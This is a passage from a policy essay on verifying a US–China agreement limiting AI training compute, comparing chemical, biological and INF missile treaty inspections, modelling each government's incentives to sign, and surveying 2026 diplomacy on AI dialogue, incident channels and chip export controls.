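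If an AI treaty capped inspections in this way, the country with more clusters would have a smaller share of them inspected. This would probably favor the United States, which has far more AI computing power than China. A cap based on total computing power would be fairer than a fixed maximum for each country.

In practice, inspectors concentrated on the most dangerous plants. For 2000, the organisation that runs the convention planned 25 inspections of 35 Schedule 1 sites, but only six inspections among about 5,500 plants in the broadest category. An AI inspectorate might similarly visit the largest clusters often and smaller ones rarely, under the same rules for every country.

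### Challenge inspections and the American exceptions

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. If one member suspects that another is hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, whether a private company, the government or the army runs it. The procedure is much more demanding than the nuclear one:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the head of the inspectorate and to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.
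2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but this requires a three-quarters majority.
3. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. It has to bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours.
5. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

The inspected state can use managed access to limit what inspectors see, for example by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. It can also negotiate which rooms they enter, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way. It has no right under the convention to refuse the inspection altogether.

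American law does provide for a refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, contains several limits:

- The president can refuse an inspection that he determines may threaten national security interests.
- Chemical samples that inspectors take in the United States may not go to a laboratory abroad.
- If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, for which it must show probable cause.

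The warrant requirement protects a constitutional right, and an American AI company would expect the same protection. The presidential veto is harder to reconcile with the convention, because using it to block a challenge inspection would probably break the United States' treaty obligations. Other countries could then cite the refusal to justify blocking inspections of their own sites. Pearson and colleagues write that the conditions the American administration accepted to ratify the convention eroded it.

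No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody has tested these exceptions in practice. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but its record doesn't show whether a government would let foreign inspectors into a military site at short notice. For an AI treaty, the American law is more informative than the convention's text, because it shows that the United States can agree to inspections anywhere and then let the president refuse them.

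Managed access would also need different rules at a data center, because logging off the computers there could hide a banned training run, whereas at a chemical plant it usually hides information unrelated to chemical weapons.

### The biological protocol that Washington rejected

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. By July 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a 218-page compromise text. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported using it as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson and colleagues.

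On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not accept the text of the Biological Weapons Protocol, even with changes. He argued that inspections would rarely catch a violator and would put legitimate secrets at risk (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Mahley began his argument about detection by saying that thousands or even tens of thousands of sites in the United States alone could be relevant to the convention, and that their number and locations often changed. Almost any sizeable biological facility could be used to make weapons. Dangerous chemicals, by contrast, came from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant would look suspicious in itself. Biological inspectors would visit a small sample of the sites on an incomplete list, mostly in the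 countries least likely to have weapons programmes.

He also thought the visits could damage companies. Inspectors might work out a plant's capacity, and therefore its likely profits, or learn how it arranged its equipment to save money. The protocol allowed companies to protect such information, but a competitor or a hostile government might then accuse them of hiding a weapon. A company could disprove the accusation only by giving up some of its secrets, and the accusation might already have damaged it by then.

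Biodefence created a similar problem for the United States government, which had the largest programme any participant had described and so had the most to lose. Mahley said the draft's exemptions would let a violator hide large projects in sites it did not have to declare. But declarations without exemptions would expose too much about American defences. A government that wanted to exempt its own military AI clusters would face the same choice, because every other party could use the exemption too.

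Pearson and colleagues replied that the protocol was never meant to list every laboratory that could make a weapon, only the most relevant ones. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40 and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Both sides could be right about the numbers, since Mahley was counting sites that could be misused and his critics were counting those that would meet the protocol's criteria. But a shorter list leaves more places to hide a programme, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

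Their stronger reply was that Mahley compared the protocol with perfect verification, when the alternative was the existing convention, which had no visits. Members exchanged information voluntarily, and their reports were patchy. Under the protocol, a government could at least ask about a suspicious gap in a declaration and request a visit. Ambassador James Leonard made a similar case in House testimony that USINFO (2001) published. He accepted that the protocol was imperfect but thought completing it would improve American security.

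Pearson and colleagues also pointed out that American negotiators had themselves pushed for fewer declarations of biodefence sites and largely succeeded, so it was odd to reject the text because its list of sites was incomplete. As further evidence, they noted that the United States submitted only about 16 of more than 450 working papers. This is weaker evidence, because a delegation can object many times without submitting a paper.

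They rejected Mahley's premise that inspections should concentrate on likely violators. Most countries would not sign a treaty that treated some members as suspects, so the same rules had to apply to all. This seems right diplomatically, but equal rules do not make a visit to a Danish vaccine plant any more likely to uncover a weapons programme in another country.

The talks then collapsed. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that most countries were unwilling to continue without the United States, the only one that did not support the protocol. The delegations could not agree on a final report because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States. But American opposition may not have been the only obstacle. Mahley complained that some governments wanted to abolish export controls in return for accepting the protocol,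 and the negotiators had long been bitterly divided.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. In September 2025 President Trump promised an American-led effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", as Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. But at the group's August 2026 session, American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). India suggested that any verification should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions.

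By the end of August, the delegations had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5 percent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft's verification section mostly covers what future talks should discuss. The convention will still have no inspections even if the final session, due on 7–11 December 2026, succeeds.

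The lower an AI treaty sets its threshold for declarations, the more it would resemble the failed protocol. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover few sites, most of them visible from space, like the large chemical plants that Mahley thought inspectors could handle. At the MIRI draft's threshold of 16, his complaint about thousands of changing sites would apply. An operator can also change what a cluster does much faster than a chemical company can convert a plant, so even a complete list of clusters would not fully solve the problem that biological sites posed.

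### Two unlike missile plants

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and never to make more. Each could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one factory on the other's territory for up to 13 years, but the two factories were very different.

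Compliance was hard to verify at the Soviet plant, at Votkinsk in the Ural region. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, one difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 on the SS-25. American inspectors weighed and measured the railcars and used imaging equipment to look inside the canisters. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

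The United States had no equivalent plant, so the treaty gave the Soviet Union the right to monitor a former missile production site. The two sides settled on a factory in Magna, Utah, where Hercules, a private company, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until June 1987, six months before the treaty was signed. Soviet inspectors could stop, weigh and measure large vehicles as they left. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States accepted monitoring there "for reasons of reciprocity".

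Magna was the only American defence plant to have Soviet inspectors on site continuously, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Congress and senior officials watched the preparations closely, and the company cooperated only after a difficult start. According to another account from the Federation, the general in charge told the local press that American escorts would ensure the inspectors did "what they have to, but no more".

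Matching rights did not end disputes about equal treatment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah. Commanders of the American team sometimes visited Magna on their trips home to see for themselves. But having inspectors at both plants also gave each side a reason to treat the other's well, since its own might suffer if it didn't.

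The two governments also linked the end of their inspections. If the Soviet Union stopped assembling similar-looking missiles for 12 consecutive months after the second year, both countries would lose the right to monitor the plants. The inspections continued for the full 13 years, and The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives their end date as 1 June 2001. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, after complaining about Russian violations for at least six years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview of the treaty. The monitors at Votkinsk might not have caught those violations, because they watched only one plant.

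The most encouraging precedent for the United States and China is that a private American company accepted Soviet inspectors so that American inspectors could monitor a Soviet state factory. In an AI agreement, Chinese inspectors might monitor a Google data center while Americans monitored a China Mobile one. The sites would not need the same owner or legal status, as long as each government thought it was getting something comparable.

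The INF inspectors also worked without entering the factories. Inspectors at the gates of a data center could similarly check whether large shipments of chips were leaving or arriving. But the operator can send out a trained model over a fibre-optic cable and start a new training run without any delivery.

### Clusters that change use within hours

Older inspection methods would work better for counting chips than for finding out what the chips had been doing. Much depends on how long the evidence of a violation lasts:

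| What inspectors look for | How easily a violator can hide it | Closest match at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Large quantities are hard to move unnoticed, and traces can remain on surfaces for years | The number of chips |
| Chemical weapons production | Cleaning a plant takes time and may leave traces | The number of chips, and heavy power and cooling equipment |
| Biological weapons production | A laboratory can destroy a culture quickly and regrow it later | What the chips are doing |
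| Missiles at a factory gate | Their size and weight can't easily be disguised | Deliveries and removals of chips |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for challenge inspections, a government secretly training a model on 100,000 H100s would get 12 hours' notice and up to 108 more before it had to let inspectors in. In that time it could save its progress, delete the obvious files and switch the chips to answering users' questions. If the inspectors stayed for the full 84 hours, the government would lose at most eight and a half days, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run that normally takes 29 days would take about 38. The inspectors would still find the chips, so the inspection would be good at exposing an undeclared cluster but bad at detecting lies about how a declared one was used.

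Surprise visits would help. Inspectors who arrived without notice on eight random days a year, as often as the Americans could open a canister at Votkinsk, would have about a 48 percent chance of arriving at least once during a 29-day training run. With 24 visits, the chance would rise to about 86 percent. They would also have to recognise the training when they saw it, and an operator that could delay them at the gate for a few hours might have time to stop the run.

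Equipment that stays on site is more likely to detect violations, because it records what happens between visits. Inspection teams under the INF Treaty kept watch day and night, and the IAEA uses unattended monitors at some nuclear sites. Power meters and network taps could do a similar job at a computing cluster, once researchers have made them reliable enough and if a resident team guards them against tampering.

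Such a team would be affordable at the largest sites. Thirty inspectors at $300,000 a year each would cost $9 million, or about 0.3 percent of the price of 100,000 H100s. At a cluster of 16 H100s, the same team would cost about 18 times as much as the chips.

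## What the imbalance means for signing in Washington and Beijing

An inspector who checks whether a country is keeping an agreement also sees things the agreement does not cover. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough that a state expects its rival to notice any cheating. But if it reveals too much, the rival may gain more by using the information to attack or out-arm the state than by keeping the agreement.

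Their formal model has one state that can arm and another that watches it. The arming state can open itself to monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also improve the watcher's chances in a war. If openness gave the watcher no military advantage, the two could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. If it does give an advantage, a deal is possible only if the minimum monitoring that deters cheating is still safe for the arming state.

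Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the building of such large ships. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which countries could quickly expand by converting civilian factories and calling up conscripts. Those limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

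A few historical cases suggest that this trade-off is severe when civilian equipment can easily do the banned work and when the site holds other secrets, both of which can be true of an AI cluster. There are too few cases to show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be riskier for a country whose government controls the press and whose military runs the relevant sites. The same checks would therefore probably be riskier for Beijing than for Washington, though Alibaba's commercial clusters should be easier to open to inspectors than the Chinese army's.

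*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a treaty that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. An inspector checking a declaration might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Better AI tools would help catch violations but would also extract more secrets from the same data. A government therefore has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records years later.

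### A simple test for signing

The trade-off can be reduced to a rough test. A government has reason to sign if:

benefit of mutual restraint > (chance of undetected cheating × loss it would cause) + own cost of exposure

For both Washington and Beijing, the chance of undetected cheating is the chance that the other government secretly breaks the limit. Exposure counts as a harm only where the agreement reveals something new. Washington can already obtain Oracle's records on ByteDance, for example, so Beijing would lose nothing more there by signing. The test is cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which better monitoring also discourages cheating.

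The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. Each government would gain 10 from mutual restraint, a benefit the Center for American Progress describes as time for AI control to catch up with AI progress. Each would lose 20 if the other side cheated undetected.

| What the parties share | Government | Chance of undetected cheating | Expected loss | Cost of exposure | Benefit minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
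| Cloud records, if all American developers rented and no Chinese ones did | Washington | 60% | 12 | 2 | −4 |
| | Beijing | 20% | 4 | 0 | +6 |
| Cloud records, with the actual mix of renting and owning | Washington | 50% | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| | Beijing | 40% | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| Full declarations with inspections | Washington | 20% | 4 | 3 | +3 |
| | Beijing | 25% | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Declarations with less detail about sensitive sites | Washington | 35% | 7 | 2 | +1 |
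| | Beijing | 30% | 6 | 3 | +1 |

American developers rent only about half of their computing power, and some Chinese developers rent too. Washington and Beijing are therefore much closer in their willingness to sign than in the extreme case behind the objection to cloud records, where Beijing signs easily and Washington refuses. Both governments still face a high chance of undetected cheating, because each would receive the records through its rival.

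Full declarations make Washington more willing to sign and Beijing less so. Washington would learn a great deal about Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and state-run clusters. Beijing would give away more and learn less, because American companies already publish much of the equivalent information. If both governments could withhold some details of sensitive sites, such as exact addresses, Washington would learn less, but both would have a reason to sign.

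Small changes in the numbers can reverse these results. If the Pentagon persuaded the White House to rate the harm from exposing its clusters at 7 rather than 3, Washington would refuse full declarations too.

The two countries may also benefit differently from restraint. Daley points out that if a lead in AI could become lasting and decisive, the leader would have little reason to join, while the country behind might welcome the agreement. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more. Suppose Washington therefore valued restraint at 6 and Beijing at 12. With full declarations, Washington would now refuse and Beijing would accept. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America had to stay ahead, which suggests that the first obstacle in Washington may be the low value it places on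 restraint rather than poor verification.

### What the governments have agreed so far

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents, but they have not agreed to limit training. The leaders agreed to start the intergovernmental dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

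On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. He said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency". This supports sharing information, but not yet letting anyone check it.

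President Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a US–China AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for AI incidents. It does not mention verification, training limits or declarations of computing power. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A treaty with an international inspectorate would probably face that objection, though two governments could inspect each other without one.

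The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation.

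A day later Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that used AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would also be harder to verify than a training limit. Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, but they consider checks on data centers workable.

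An incident channel requires much less of either government. Each decides what to report, so it faces almost no harm from exposure, and the channel sets no limit that the other side could break in secret. It would give officials some practice in exchanging sensitive information about AI, but it would reveal little about who had large clusters.

### What researchers from both countries propose

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues, whose team includes Chinese and Western researchers. They recommend turning broad goals for AI into specific claims that an outsider can check. For example, "keep AI under human control" is too vague to verify, but an outsider could test the claim that "this cluster performed no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP".

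The paper describes verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, three approaches that could complement one another. Cloud records and inspectors seem to belong to oversight, cryptographic evidence to proof, and devices in chips or data centers to infrastructure. Shih and colleagues do not claim that Washington and Beijing would accept any particular combination, and say finding an acceptable one will involve discussions with officials and industry. They also want the two countries to develop verification methods in ways both can trust, which matters because a government would be foolish to rely on a device that only its rival had examined.

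Some Chinese researchers are open to outside checks of this kind. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong favours records that reveal any tampering and are not held only by the developer, and notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Dong is one scholar, writing about the safety of AI models rather than a treaty on computing power. But such proofs would reduce the harm from exposure, which in the illustration above stops Beijing from accepting full declarations.

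The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This preparation need not wait for an agreement on limits.

### Matching sites and choosing the order

If each country opened the same number of sites, they could expose very different amounts of computing power. One site each might mean exchanging access to SpaceX's Colossus 2 for access to Huawei's much smaller Horinger campus. It would be fairer to match sites by type and open the same share of computing power within each type. The 1987 missile treaty similarly paired a private American factory with a Soviet state one.

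The agreement should classify clusters by what they do rather than who owns them. State-owned China Mobile's cloud would then be in the same category as Amazon's commercial cloud, and Amazon's classified regions would be grouped with the Chinese army's clusters.

Negotiators might then leave military clusters until last. The nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might never have accepted inspections of those bases, and that partial monitoring may have been enough. The precedent is weaker for AI because Iran still needed nuclear material from the monitored plants to build a bomb on an unmonitored base, whereas a military cluster that already has its chips can carry out a whole training run by itself. A treaty that left out military clusters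 would therefore need a reliable count of the chips going into them.

Phased entry would let the parties start before solving such problems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The United States and China might begin with incident reports, then exchange regional totals of computing power, then list individual sites and admit inspectors. A binding limit on training would come last. Until then, there would be no limit for either to break in secret, and each would only have to decide whether the information it received was worth the information it gave away.

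One side could stop at the stage that suits it best. If the parties began with cloud records, Beijing could study how OpenAI and Anthropic use their computing power and then refuse to declare Chinese in-house clusters. Washington could not take the information back. Each stage should therefore be acceptable even if the next one never happens.

The imbalance is a good reason to exchange declarations before cloud records. Even a rough declaration of total computing power would show how much of it the records were likely to miss, and satellites could partly check the entries for the largest sites. The parties could then agree on inspections of in-house clusters at the same time as they agreed to share records on rented ones. But Beijing would concede more at the start, since outsiders know much less about its chips, and it might ask for something in return.

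### Chips for those who join

American chips are the obvious thing to offer. The United States could let members of an agreement buy or rent chips that it withheld from others, as Heim and colleagues raised in 2024. In the illustration, Beijing falls 1 short of the threshold for accepting full declarations, so chip access worth 3 would put it 2 above the threshold.

Beijing wants the export rules reopened. But according to Stanciuc, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that the AI talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how the dialogue relates to those controls among the unsettled questions. American policy then moved further from an exchange when, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those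 in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the meeting.

The offer becomes less valuable as China makes more and better chips. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right about both, Beijing is willing to accept weaker chips for now in order to become independent later. Chinese commentators have argued that further restrictions would only speed up the push for independence, according to Asia Times.

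The small number of H200 orders doesn't prove that Chinese developers have enough computing power, since many of them still rent it abroad. A memory shortage will probably hold Huawei back until about 2028, so American chips may be most useful in a bargain before then. If the value of access to those chips fell from 3 to 0.5, Beijing would again have slightly more reason to refuse full declarations than to accept them.

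Selling more chips to China would also make cheating more dangerous. Sales records would make new Nvidia chips easier to count than Huawei's, but the Nvidia chips' lower power use would make a hidden cluster harder to spot. Once China had the chips, Washington could not easily take them back.

Rented access would avoid that last problem, because a provider can cut it off at once. It would also produce cloud records outside Beijing's control, so Beijing would probably value it less than a sale, especially if the provider were American. The new American restrictions make this exchange harder to offer and may lead Chinese developers to do more of their training in China.

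### Countries whose computing American companies run

A deal between Washington and Beijing would also affect countries that had no part in negotiating it. In some of them, the only known data center operators are American. If the United States declared those sites and shared their cloud records, China would learn about developers in, say, Malaysia or Spain that had never agreed to be watched by either government.

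Such a country would apply the signing test differently, because it would get most of the benefit of American and Chinese restraint whether or not it cooperated. If its cooperation added only 1 to that benefit but exposed secrets worth 3, it would do better to stay out and let the two powers restrain each other.

Daley notes that a real agreement would need help from the states that host chips and cloud services. A host government could refuse to admit inspectors or forbid a company to send records abroad. It could also let developers from either country train on clusters that the agreement did not cover. China might be able to offer some hosts an alternative to American providers, since Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026.

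Washington and Beijing could make cooperation more attractive to host countries by asking them for less information. A host might confirm a data center's size and owner but report on individual customers only when their use approached the training limit. It would also need a say in how the two powers used the information, and perhaps the right to see what they had declared about sites on its territory. If Washington instead threatened to withdraw American cloud services, it would confirm the fear that already makes some governments distrust American record holders.

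Host countries might even help verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a site and report only whether the state was complying, so that the state would not have to reveal its secrets to a rival. But both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and to keep out spies. If an American company operated a data center in Malaysia, having Malaysian officials read its records would not be enough to make the site neutral.

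### When an uneven agreement is worth signing

A government can benefit from an agreement even if its rival is harder to watch. The signing test compares a country's own gains and losses, and it doesn't require both sides to see equally well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that governments have pursued arms control for stability and advantage as well as disarmament. It describes how the Nixon administration combined these aims in negotiating the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. An American president might likewise accept more scrutiny than China does if the limit itself favored the United States.

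Undetected cheating also matters less when the cheater gains little from it. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less. A hidden AI project with a small share of the world's chips might likewise fall far behind projects that continued in the open, as the AI Futures Project expects under Plan A. If Washington's loss from undetected cheating were 5 instead of 20, cloud records alone would pass its test even in the extreme case where no Chinese developer rented cloud computing. The expected loss of 3 and the harm of 2 from exposure would together be less than the benefit of 10. This would not hold under a strict limit on training, because a developer with a hidden cluster could overtake those that complied.

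Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which each country warns the other of large training runs but both may continue. Suppose this is worth only 3 to each government. A missed warning would leave a government little worse off than it is today, so let that loss also be 3. Even with a 50 percent chance of an undetected run and a loss of 1 from exposure, expected losses would total 2.5, and both governments would have a slight reason to sign. This assumes that neither would treat the other's silence as proof that no large run was under way. A government that cut back its own intelligence gathering because it had received no warnings could end up worse off than without the agreement.

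Domestic politics might still defeat an agreement that passed the test. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would tolerate, as well as seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. An American opponent of an AI agreement could similarly point to one unmonitored Chinese army cluster and call the system inadequate. Negotiators could prepare for this by agreeing in advance how large a hidden training run the checks must detect and how quickly, then testing whether the checks can do so.
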